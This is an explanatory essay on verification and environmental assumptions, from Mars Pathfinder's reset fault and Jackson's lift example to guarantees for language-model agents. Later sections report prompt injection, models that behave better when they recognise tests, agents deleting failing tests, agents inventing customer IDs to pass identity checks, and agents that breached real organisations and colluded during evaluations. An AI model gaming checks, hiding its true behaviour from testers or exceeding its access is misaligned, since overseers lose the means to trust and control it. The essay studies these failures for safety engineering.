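*NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997) describes a different fix, in which engineers raised the priority of the affected task and adjusted others. Permanently changing priorities would have altered the timing of the whole program. Priority inheritance raises a task's priority only while another task is waiting for its lock, so the article may be a loose description of the fix Reeves reports. Reeves's account is more likely to be right because it is first-hand and identifies the exact setting.

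To fix the software, engineers compared the program on board the lander with the one they wanted and sent only the differences. Special software on the lander then changed the stored program, making many checks as it did so. This method needs checks because a list of differences gives the right result only if the program on board is exactly the one the engineers think it is. In the popular version of the story, engineers typed the fix into the running computer through a shell, a program that accepts typed commands. The lander had a shell, but the team didn't use it for this fix.

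According to Dr. Dobb's, the lander could store two versions of its software, and the team always kept one original copy so the computer could start from it if a patch went wrong.

Reeves doesn't say when the patch was uploaded. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Pathfinder's Communication Mishaps Halted" (1997) reports that the mission manager, Richard Cook, mentioned newly uploaded software at a 22 July briefing. But he was talking about communications problems, so he may have meant a different change.

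### Why the tests had missed it

The fault could appear only while the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. Reeves says the prelaunch tests went only up to what the team considered the best case for data rates and science. On Mars, data came back faster than in that best case, so the lander did more science than the tests had covered.

Lloyd Keith, the JPL engineer responsible for the flight computer and operating system, gave McHale a slightly different reason. He said the team had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at once. Both explanations could be true. If Keith is right, raising the rates in the tests wouldn't alone have been enough to reveal the fault, because it occurred only when several tasks were busy at the same time.

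The team also missed this lock, which was inside a commercial product, although they had protected other shared data in the flight software against priority inversion. Reeves says that nobody decided to leave the option off. "We just missed it," he writes, and he advises anyone flying commercial software to make sure they know how it works. JPL's later coding standard advises using messages, but that advice has limits, because Pathfinder's messaging system contained the lock that caused the trouble.

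The team had seen the fault before landing and tried to track it down, but couldn't reproduce it. They were also busy with the landing software, which had to control what NASA's press kit calls a completely automated sequence lasting four and a half minutes. They gave the unexplained reset a lower priority and ran out of time.

### Was the landing software the right priority?

Reeves argues that the team had its "priorities right" because it knew this fault would lead to a reset and had designed the spacecraft to survive one. The computer could recover the data in its memory after a reset as long as it had power. The team had also tested whether the software could get through several resets during the descent. If the radio receiver had failed on landing, the lander could have carried out a 60-day mission by itself, including deploying the rover.

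A mistake in the landing software could have destroyed the spacecraft, while a reset on the surface lost at most a day's work. JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Concludes Primary Science Mission* announced in August that the lander had completed its primary mission despite the resets.

Reeves's argument is weaker on when the fault could occur. The team ranked the fault by its effect without knowing its cause, so they couldn't be sure of its timing. According to the press kit, Pathfinder would also collect atmospheric data on the way down, so at least one of the conditions for the fault may have been present during the landing. A reset in the middle of the descent would have been much harder to survive than one on the ground. The tests of resets during descent are therefore the most important part of Reeves's defence, because without them the team would have been risking the mission on a fault they didn't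 understand.

One of the safeguards he lists could resume an interrupted activity after a reset, but the team didn't use it until later in the surface mission. Using it from the start might have saved much of the work lost in the first resets.

Given a fault they couldn't reproduce and a landing they couldn't postpone, the team's ranking was reasonable.

### What a repair from Earth needs

Repair from Earth is a delayed form of oversight. The lander's software dealt with each reset as it happened, and engineers on Earth could only prevent later ones.

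Repair after launch is possible only if the spacecraft survives the fault and can still receive commands. A lander that crashes because of a software error cannot be patched. Pathfinder could not be repaired after its last transmission on 27 September, probably because its battery had failed. According to the mission log, the rover was due on 29 September and 5 October to begin instructions stored for a loss of contact, but nobody could see whether it did.

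Engineers also need enough information from the spacecraft. Rob Manning, one of Pathfinder's engineers, recalls in an article from NASA (2013) that shortly before the landing, the team began to doubt which of two software versions was running. They had barely ten minutes to send a command to restart the computer with the right one, and the signal would take another eleven to arrive. A query and reply would have taken 22 minutes, before the 11 for the command, and they had only about 21 in total. The spacecraft also wasn't set up to report its version number. They didn't want to restart the computer so close to landing unless they were certain, so they went looking for a colleague who might know. Keeping a second version on board makes a bad patch less dangerous, but it also allows this kind of confusion.

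A faithful testbed and enough time to use it make a repair much safer, as they did on Pathfinder.

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which travelled to Mars with Perseverance, needed a repair before its first flight. On 9 April 2021, a watchdog timer, which stops a program that takes too long to reach a certain point, ended a rotor test as the computer tried to switch to flight mode. JPL prepared new flight software but first tried sending a few extra commands that changed the timing of the switch. The engineers expected this to work about 85 percent of the time, and it worked for the first flight on 19 April. At that rate, the chance of all four starts succeeding is 0.85<sup>4</sup>, or about 52 percent. The fourth attempt, on 29 April, failed, and the helicopter flew the next day. An imperfect repair was acceptable because a failed start left the helicopter safely on the ground.

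In 2024, JPL repaired a computer on Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977, without a working copy of that computer on the ground. The probe had stopped sending readable data in November 2023 but could still receive commands. In March, engineers obtained a readout of the computer's memory and found that about 3 percent of it was corrupted, probably because of a failed chip. No single free space elsewhere in memory could hold all the affected code, so they split it up, stored the pieces in different places and corrected the references between them. They sent the first part on 18 April. Signals took about 22.5 hours each way, and on 20 April the engineers learned that the change had worked. They could take months over the repair because the probe was in no immediate danger, and the memory readout gave them much of the information a ground copy would have.

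## What a guarantee assumes about the world

Mars Pathfinder's computer began resetting when data came back from Mars faster than in the best case its team had tested. Tests, simulations and model checking support a conclusion only if the world behaves as the engineers assumed.

### The form of a guarantee

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement that engineers often mix together. With slightly different letters from his, they are:

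- A, which describes how the environment behaves whatever the software does
- S, which specifies what the software does
- G, the property that people want to hold

A guarantee then has the form

A, S ⊢ G

which means that anyone who accepts A and S can deduce G without knowing anything else about the environment.

Jackson's main example is a lift. The software has to stop the car level with a floor, but it can't sense the car's exact position. It can only control the motor and read a sensor at each floor. Suppose A includes these two statements:

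- As the car rises, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor.
- After the motor switches off, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

If S requires the software to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops 8.25 − 8 = 0.25 inches below the floor, which is close enough. Now suppose the brake wears until the car rises 12 inches before halting. The car then stops 12 − 8.25 = 3.75 inches above the floor, and a passenger trips. The software still meets S and the deduction is still valid, but A is now false.

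Computer scientists call an assumption A about the environment, paired with a guarantee G about the component, an assume-guarantee contract. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a component meets its contract if it satisfies A ⇒ G (if A, then G). That statement is true whenever A is false, so a component can meet its contract even when people get hurt. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) that nobody can confirm A until the environment is fixed. Verification before deployment therefore doesn't generally rule out errors in use.

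The statement that the car always halts after 8 inches is true only if nothing else, such as a worn brake, a broken cable or a mechanic working in the shaft, affects the car. An engineer who relies on it makes the closed-world assumption that everything that can affect the system is in the model used to check it. Jackson warns that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. In practice, engineers can only look for assumptions that are reliable enough.

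### Where a spacecraft team gets its assumptions

The Earth Observing-1 team took most of its assumptions from people who already knew the satellite. Cichy and colleagues explain that the team studied past observations to learn which commands a picture needed. Formal operating procedures provided time limits, such as 19 minutes for the Hyperion instrument and 60 for the other main camera. Operators supplied spreadsheets of timing rules, such as how long before or after first contact with a ground station each step of a transmission should start.

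The team could also check some of these assumptions against data from the satellite. They fed the autonomous software recorded results of real commands and compared the state its model predicted with the satellite's recorded state. Any difference could mean the model was wrong.

Several features of spaceflight made this work manageable:

- The satellite accepted a fixed list of commands, each with a defined effect.
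- Engineers knew the hardware, although Cichy and colleagues note that one-of-a-kind parts can be hard to characterise.
- Orbits, gravity and sunlight follow physical laws that nobody can change.
- One organisation operated the satellite.
- The hazards in the team's analysis were mistakes and failures, such as an instrument left on too long. Nobody in the model was trying to cause them.

A computer can work out the assumptions for small, regular components. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains that an algorithm can construct the "weakest assumption" of any finite-state component for a given safety property, which is the least demanding condition on the environment under which the property holds. Engineers can then compare any proposed environment with this condition.

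### Three kinds of mistake

The mistakes behind the failures on these missions fall into three kinds:

| Mistake | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The Remote Agent's testers thought that turns took at most 20 minutes. Earth Observing-1's instruments started recording several seconds later than the model predicted. |
| Missing event | ispace's engineers did not expect the measured height to jump by 3 km unless the sensor was faulty. |
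| Wrong requirement | Earth Observing-1's executive wouldn't switch on a radio without readings that were valid only once it was on. |

Strictly speaking, a wrong requirement is a mistake in S or G, but it often comes from a false belief about the world, as it did with the radio.

Engineers need different methods to find each kind of error. They can often catch a wrong parameter by measuring it or testing a wider range of values, but neither method will reveal an event missing from the model. Someone who understands the system's purpose has to notice a wrong requirement.

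All three combined to cause the crash of the European lander Schiaparelli. According to *ExoMars 2016*, the public summary of ESA's inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the parachute model left out sideways movement and changes in the parachute's area as it filled with air. The predicted turning rate was therefore too low, which is a wrong parameter.

The missing event was the motion sensor reaching its limit. Spaceflight101 reports that the engineers never firmly specified how the guidance software should respond to it. Their hardware testbed couldn't have revealed the problem either, because they had no way to make its copy of the sensor sense motion during a simulated landing. They used the copy only to check its wiring and whether its readings had the correct sign.

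The wrong requirement covered disagreements between the radar and the motion sensor. When the radar came on, the software compared their measurements. If they disagreed for more than five seconds, the software had to use the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible. That reasoning was sound but incomplete. The radar was working properly, but the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong, and no rule required the software to check it.

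### The same form for a language-model agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of text. A language-model agent is one that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, for example to read email, edit files or run other programs. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) explains that these agents are hard to verify in advance because formal methods need complete models of a system and fixed assumptions, while language models are partly random, their reasoning is opaque, and their developers keep updating them.

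**Inputs.** On Earth Observing-1, a picture of a volcano could affect which target the satellite photographed next, but it couldn't contain a command. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so a web page or document that an agent opens may contain text written to divert it from its task, an attack called prompt injection. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that succeeded more than 84 percent of the time on a benchmark for agent security. The benchmark dates from 2024, so that figure may not apply to current agents.

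The number of possible inputs is also enormous. Language models read text in short pieces called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a message of just 20 tokens has

100,000<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>100</sup>

possible forms. Size alone doesn't make checking impossible, since the SMV model checker handled 10<sup>50</sup> states by using short logical conditions to describe huge sets of them. Nobody has a comparably short description of all the texts that would lead a language model to delete a file. Without one, engineers can't write down the weakest assumption under which the agent is safe.

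An agent's tools often connect it to systems that other people change without telling whoever tested the agent. Even a simple program can fail this way. Sokolsky and colleagues describe one that calculates the distance travelled from a stream of positions, each on its own line. If the data supplier removes the line breaks, one version of the program reads the whole stream as a single line, uses the first position and ignores the rest. The distance is then wrong, but nothing triggers an alarm because every number the program reads is within the permitted range.

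Another version of the program handles missing line breaks but fails if a new sensor adds the altitude to each position, because it reads the altitude as the time of the next entry. Both versions meet the original specification, so a tester who tried only the original format couldn't tell which change would break which version.

A new version of a language model is a much bigger change than the patch the Deep Space 1 project refused, because it may alter the agent's response to any input. Bensalem and colleagues say that the form of a contract can stay the same after such an update, but that engineers must use new runs to re-estimate the probability of meeting it. Even without an update, the same instruction may produce different plans on different occasions.

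### Nineteen minutes and a tidy repository

The task itself is often as hard to pin down as the environment. Compare "the instrument is never on for longer than 19 minutes" with "tidy up this code repository". (A repository holds a software project's files and usually their history.)

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, give three conditions that a requirement has to meet before programmers can use it as a specification:

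- It mentions only things that the software can sense or cause.
- It restricts only things that the software controls directly.
- It depends only on what has already happened.

The 19-minute limit is easy to put in this form. Suppose the instrument always switches off within 10 seconds of receiving the command. The guarantee then has these parts:

- A: the command arrives, and the instrument is off within 10 seconds.
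- S: the software sends the command no later than 18 minutes 50 seconds after switching the instrument on.
- G: the instrument is never on for longer than 19 minutes.

S meets all three conditions, and a model checker or a simple timer can check it. A is short enough for an engineer to test each part.

For the repository, it isn't even clear what the task covers, since "tidy up" could mean anything from correcting the indentation to deleting half the code. Jackson and Zave raise the same problem with software for a zoo turnstile. The requirement could be to operate the turnstile, admit visitors or make the zoo profitable. If it is to make a profit, the programmers might reasonably recommend selling the zoo. An experienced colleague would probably guess what "tidy up" covers from context, but someone has to define it in writing for a checking tool.

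Here are some properties that a program could check, with a way to satisfy each one and still do the task badly:

| Checkable property | How a bad result could satisfy it |
|---|---|
| All tests pass at the end | The agent deletes the failing tests |
| Every test that passed before still passes, and the test files are unchanged | The agent breaks a feature that has no test |
| The agent deletes no file that another file in the repository mentions | It deletes a script that a colleague runs by hand every month |
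| A style checker gives fewer warnings | The agent turns off some of the checker's rules |
| No file outside the repository changes | The agent does nothing |

These properties are still useful because each one except the first rules out some kind of damage or measures some improvement. A careful engineer could close several of the gaps, for instance by forbidding changes to the style checker's settings, but the complete list would still describe only some of what the person meant by "tidy".

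Better wording can't close the gap with the colleague's script, because nothing in the repository records that she uses it. In a similar example from Jackson, a customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but no software could meet it with ordinary lift equipment, which can't distinguish between passengers.

Sometimes engineers can replace such a requirement with a weaker one. In Jackson and Zave's zoo example, everyone who has paid should be able to enter. A turnstile can't ensure that, because a queue or a police cordon might block the way, so they require only that the software doesn't prevent entry. For the repository, "the agent deletes nothing that anyone needs" could become "the agent deletes nothing without a backup that it can't alter". A program can check this, and the colleague could recover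 her script, though only after discovering that it was gone.

### Whether tests can fill the gap

If engineers can't specify an agent's task or its environment, they can still give it many sample tasks and count the failures. As with simulated landings, n independent tests without a failure put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. This bound applies to real use only if the test conditions resemble real use and the agent behaves the same way in both.

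The first condition is harder to meet for an agent than it was for a lander. InSight's engineers could draw winds and air densities from models that other experts had studied. Nobody has a comparable model of everything people will ask an agent to do, or of every document it will read. Bensalem and colleagues add that each of an agent's steps depends on the earlier ones. Standard statistical bounds therefore don't apply directly to the individual steps of a long run.

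The second condition fails if the agent can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Suppose it recognises a fraction q of the tests and never fails those, but fails at rate p in the other tests and in real use. Testers will see failures at a rate of only (1 − q)p. After n clean tests, the bound on real failures is therefore

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − q)n)

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent if the agent recognises none of them as tests and 1 percent if it recognises 90 percent. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no bound. The testers usually don't know what fraction the agent recognises.

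Researchers have found evidence that this can happen. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

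*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on a simple classifier trained to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use, based on the internal activity of six models rather than what they write. For every model, the classifier scored above 0.7 at the best layer. The score is the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random real one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All six models therefore contain information about the difference, but the result does not show that this information affects their behaviour.

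Other results differ on how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect may therefore depend heavily on the model and the test. I think this is a reason to measure it for each model, not to dismiss testing. But at least once, a model seemed to recognise an evaluation, and the outside evaluator therefore declined to assess its alignment, meaning whether its aims matched its developers' intentions.

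The Remote Agent also behaved differently in flight than on the ground, but the difference came from the timing of its tasks. Engineers could have removed the difference by reproducing flight conditions closely enough. To do the same for a model that recognises tests, they would have to remove every clue it uses, and they don't have a list of them.

Testers also assume that an agent can reach only what they have provided. In mid-2026, two developers disclosed that this had been false:

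- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI published an account in August, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

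These tests measured hacking skills, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would do this during office work. But they show that testing an agent can itself cause harm. A mistake on a spacecraft testbed might damage the testbed, but it couldn't crash the spacecraft.

The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in also violated the 3/n bound's assumption that runs are independent. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the evaluation and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Testers therefore could not have treated these as 1,200 separate trials.

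### A difference of degree

One could reply that spacecraft don't operate in a closed world either, so they differ from language-model agents only in degree. Earth Observing-1 is good evidence for this. Its planner deleted a contact with the ground after operators unexpectedly switched the radio on, and it later stopped working because a new ground procedure deleted a file. In both cases, people changed something the software depended on, much as a colleague might change a file that an agent is using.

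At the other extreme, an office task can be nearly closed. Suppose an agent reads invoices and sorts them into three folders. The program around it offers no other tool, and a person approves every payment. Engineers can guarantee that the agent never pays anyone, whatever an invoice says, because the guarantee depends on the surrounding program, not the language model. That program is ordinary software, so they can check it with standard methods.

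They can't give the same guarantee that every invoice will go into the right folder. The model might still misfile a misleading invoice, and they would have to measure the error rate again for each new version. But a misfiled invoice does limited harm if the person approving payments checks it properly.

The reply is right that no sharp line separates spacecraft from agents, but the invoice task is nearly closed because its designers removed almost all the agent's tools. People want open-ended agents partly because such agents can use many tools on tasks nobody has described in advance, and each new tool adds assumptions about the system it connects to.

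A longer list of assumptions doesn't capture the difference an adversary makes. Martian winds can fall outside a lander's model, but an adversary can keep searching for inputs that cause failure. Suppose one input in a million would make an agent do something harmful. Ten thousand ordinary inputs, whether in testing or in use, would have only about a 1 percent chance of including one. But an attacker who finds a harmful input can send it every time. The failure rate for those tasks could then rise from one in a million to nearly 100 percent, although the agent hasn't changed.

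## Guarantees in advance for language-model agents

Tests on ordinary inputs offer little protection against an attacker, but a proof covers every input. Engineers can try to prove a property of the language model itself, or of a smaller program that its actions have to pass through. If they can do neither, they can still estimate how likely a failure is.

### Proofs about the network

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation using numbers, called parameters, that training has set. Researchers have tools for proving properties of smaller networks. For example, they might prove that changing the brightness of each pixel in a particular picture by up to 1 percent will never change an image classifier's answer.

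A tiny network shows how this works. It takes a number x between −1 and 1 and has two units, each of which replaces a negative value with zero:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The tool first finds limits for each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, which doesn't settle the question. The tool then splits the problem into cases:

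- If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1.
- If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives at most 1.

The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds for infinitely many values of x.

Each extra unit in a neural network can double the number of cases a verification tool may have to check. Researchers often test these tools on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each of its networks has 300 units, so there could be up to 2<sup>300</sup> (about 10<sup>90</sup>) cases. Tools can still prove useful properties of these networks because tight limits on the units' values settle most cases at once, and because each network takes only five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft.

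An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model by current standards, has about 20 billion, or 1.5 million times as many. Verification tools have also handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly for slight changes to particular pictures. In the annual contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), eight teams ran their tools on 25 sets of problems. The organisers used hardware of equal cost and made the teams fix their settings before seeing the final problems. The contest gives the field a fair way to measure its progress, but on networks far smaller than current language models. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, calls exhaustive verification of modern language models computationally infeasible.

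Even a much faster tool would need a property to prove, and "dangerous texts" is harder to define mathematically than "slightly different pictures." An agent also runs its network thousands of times during a task and receives new information along the way, so a proof about one run would cover only a small part of the task.

### A guard in front of the tools

An agent can act only through its tools, so engineers can check each action without proving anything about the model. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system that turns a request in plain English into a program that does this checking. In one of their sample requests, an agent may not send emails to addresses outside the company. The system would handle it roughly like this:

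1. A language model writes a short Python function that receives the recipients' addresses and answers "allow" or "deny".
2. A language model also writes the conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. One might be that if the answer is "allow", every address belongs to the company.
3. A language model looks for ambiguities, such as whether contractors count as part of the company, and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
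4. A language model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a maximum number of attempts.
5. Nagini, a verification tool for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If it fails, the language model uses the error report to revise its work.
6. While the agent runs, a language model extracts the recipients from the agent's text, and the function decides whether the email may go out.

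The proof in step 5 covers lists of any length, which no set of tests could do. But language models write both the function and the conditions from the same request, so they may make the same mistake in both. If both accept any address that ends in "company.com", Nagini will prove the function correct, and the agent will be allowed to email someone at "notcompany.com". Earth Observing-1 had the same weakness where its executive's checks came from the planner's own model. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is sound only if the user has checked that the conditions match what they want.

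The proof also doesn't cover the language model that extracts the recipients in step 6. The instructions for writing the function include an example in which the text names alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson" as recipients, and the correct answer includes dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the text. This is only an illustration, but if the email tool then used a different address for Dona, the email would go to an address the function hadn't approved.

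Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark with four kinds of attack, including hidden instructions and false entries in the agent's memory. They compared it with a simpler guard, in which a language model receives the same information and judges each action directly. Both guards stopped every attack, but they differed in how many tasks the agent could still complete:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no guard | Tasks completed with no guard | With the simpler guard | With VeriGuard |
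|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The proof's contribution is harder to determine. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attacks' success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The proof may still matter for inputs outside the benchmark. The attacks also predate VeriGuard, so they were not designed to get around it.

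The number of completed tasks depended heavily on what happened after a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task at the first violation stopped every attack but also kept the agent from completing any task. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and letting it make a new plan raised completion to 62.1 percent, but 11.9 percent of attacks succeeded. Blocking the suspicious tool call as well gave the best results.

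### A payment limit that holds whatever the model writes

Engineers can avoid the problem in step 6 by having the guard read the tool call itself, so that it checks exactly what the tool will do. Suppose an agent can pay bills only through this function, which allows $500 a day:

```
spent = 0        (returns to 0 at midnight)

pay(payee, amount):
    if amount is not a whole number: refuse
    if amount <= 0: refuse
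    if spent + amount > 500: refuse
    spent = spent + amount
    send amount to payee
```

`spent` provably never exceeds 500. It starts at 0, and each call either refuses and leaves it unchanged, or adds an amount after checking that the new total will be within 500. If the total was within the limit before a call, it is therefore still within the limit afterwards, so the limit holds after any number of calls, whatever the language model has read or written.

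The first check is needed because many programming languages have a special value called "not a number", and comparing it with anything gives "false". Without that check, a request to pay "not a number" would pass the other two. The total would then also become "not a number", and every later payment would pass too.

The proof also assumes that the function handles one call at a time. Suppose the agent has spent $200 and makes two calls at once, each for $300. If both calls check the total before either updates it, both will pass and the agent will have spent $800. This resembles the race condition that stalled the Remote Agent, and a critical section would fix it too.

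Another assumption is that the agent has no other way to pay. If it also has a web browser and the company's bank password, it can bypass the limit. The requirement itself also needs careful wording, because an agent could spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.

The function can't check whether the agent is paying the right invoice. If a forged invoice for $240 arrives alongside a real one for the same amount, the function will allow payment of either. The engineers could add a list of approved payees, which would stop a payment to the forger's account but not a second payment to a real supplier. They could record which invoices the agent has paid, but a supplier might still send a bill for goods that never arrived. Each rule relies on a correct record, and someone still has to judge whether the company owes the money.

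Still, the limit is valuable. In a 30-day month, an attacker with complete control of the model could steal at most $15,000 through this function, and the company can decide in advance whether it could bear that loss.

Researchers have begun to apply the same reasoning to the software that connects a model to its tools, by proving that the software enforces its rules whatever actions the model requests.

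### Wrong rules and unfinished tasks

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents, and conclude that the main bottleneck is writing the rules correctly. In one test, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1 percent were grammatical, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best model trained specifically for the task got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time.

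A rule can be grammatical and still wrong. Take the instruction "don't delete the file until you have backed it up". A model might translate it as

□(delete → ◇backup)

which means that whenever the agent deletes the file, it must eventually back it up. An agent could satisfy this by deleting the file first and then running a backup that no longer includes it. A model checker would find no violation.

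GPT-4o came out in 2024, so newer models may do much better. Dantas and colleagues give these percentages their lowest certainty rating, as they do for seven of their nine main findings. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible older papers that the first search had missed. Their review is therefore a better guide to the kinds of problems in this field than to how large those problems are.

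In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied runtime checks by running two small models through 2,970 simulated conversations with airline and shop customers. In some runs, a separate step used the same model to check each proposed action against the company's rules. In most settings, the agents completed a task without breaking a rule less than 5 percent of the time. Many invented a customer's identification number to get past the identity check. Planning and checking together made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

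Dantas and colleagues report that the checks blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. Sah and colleagues say something similar in one place, but elsewhere they give 94 percent as the highest share of conversations in which the checker intervened. The second description matches the measure they define, so it is probably correct. If their checker rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the third anyway.

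The experiment therefore shows little about a guard that never gives way, such as the payment limit. It does show that small models often fail to find a permitted way to finish a task after a refusal. A larger model with better support may find one. Dantas and colleagues describe a system, Agent-C, that produces a permitted alternative when a tool call would break a rule. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

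### Putting a number on the risk

When engineers can't prove that an agent will never fail, they can try to calculate how likely it is to fail. Koohestani's AgentGuard monitors an agent as it works and estimates how often each action leads from one stage of a task to another. A model checker then uses these frequencies to calculate the probability of different outcomes.

Suppose an agent that repairs software succeeds on 30 percent of its attempts, tries again after 60 percent and gives up after 10 percent. Its chance s of eventually succeeding satisfies

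s = 0.3 + 0.6s

because after a retry it is back where it started. This gives s = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75 percent. The expected number of attempts is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the expected number for some other agent came out at 50, an operator might stop it before it wasted more money.

The calculation assumes that the tenth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent tries its best ideas first, 75 percent is too optimistic. Developers could define "tenth attempt" as a separate stage, but they have to choose the stages by hand, and each extra stage leaves less data for the others. Rare disasters are a bigger problem. If the agent has deleted no files in 300 attempts, the observed frequency is zero, but the data are compatible with a true rate of up to 1 percent.

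ProbGuard, a similar system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, uses its model to predict violations. In a single study of simulated household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent, with 80.4 percent of tasks completed. This is a large improvement, but about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained.

Bensalem and colleagues propose combining the probabilities from three layers of checks. In their example, a care worker asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and would reject a plan that left out the water. The second checks the current surroundings, and would block a visit to a room where a medical procedure was taking place. The third controls the robot's movements as it drives.

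Each layer has its own contract, whose guarantee holds with some probability. The chance that all three guarantees hold is

P(first) × P(second, if the first holds) × P(third, if both hold)

If each of these is 99 percent, the result is about 97 percent. Engineers may know only how often each layer works overall, not whether the layers tend to fail together. In that case they can add up the three failure rates, since the chance of at least one failure can't be higher than their sum. Three failure rates of 1 percent give at least a 97 percent chance that nothing fails. If each layer fails 40 percent of the time, the sum is 120 percent and the bound is uninformative.

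Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean a bound of this kind, not a proof. With a bound of 97 percent, a robot could fail on about 30 of 1,000 tasks. To keep expected failures to at most one in 1,000 tasks, engineers could allow each layer to fail once in 3,000. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 9,000 independent runs of each layer without a failure to support that figure at 95 percent confidence. Even then, the figure wouldn't cover requests chosen by an attacker.

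### A language model plans a drive on Mars

Rover drivers normally guide Perseverance with waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL had Claude, a language model from Anthropic, choose the waypoints. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify rocks, sand ripples and other hazards.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model information from their years of driving the rover. The model then joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised its own work and revised it. It wrote the commands in a language that JPL had developed for earlier rovers.

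JPL's engineering team then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's expected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables shows how much detail the engineers examined, not how many different situations they tried.

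JPL's engineers also reviewed the route and, Anthropic reports, made only minor changes. At a narrow corridor, for example, ground-level pictures that the model hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital pictures did, so the drivers adjusted that part of the route. JPL describes the route as created without input from human route planners, which fits Anthropic's account only if JPL means the first version. Perseverance drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

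The engineers checked the route the language model produced, so they didn't need to prove anything about the model itself. A route is a short list of waypoints that an expert can read, and it doesn't change after the review. The model could have produced a different route if they had asked again, but that didn't matter once they had one they were willing to send. The rover's own navigation software, which had a long record on Mars, still steered around obstacles between the waypoints.

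This method works when an agent can submit a complete plan before acting. It works less well when each step depends on the result of the last, as in most office tasks, because reviewers would have to approve every step. Reviewers also have to be able to judge the plan, which JPL's drivers could do because they had planned such routes themselves for years. Anthropic says the engineers expect the method to halve their planning time, but two drives are too few to show how often the model would make a serious mistake.

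### The dispute over guarantees

David Dalrymple and others proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their programme, an AI system would need a quantitative safety guarantee based on a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that world. The guarantee could be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The payment function is a very small example. Its world is a bank account, its specification is the daily limit, and its proof takes a few lines.

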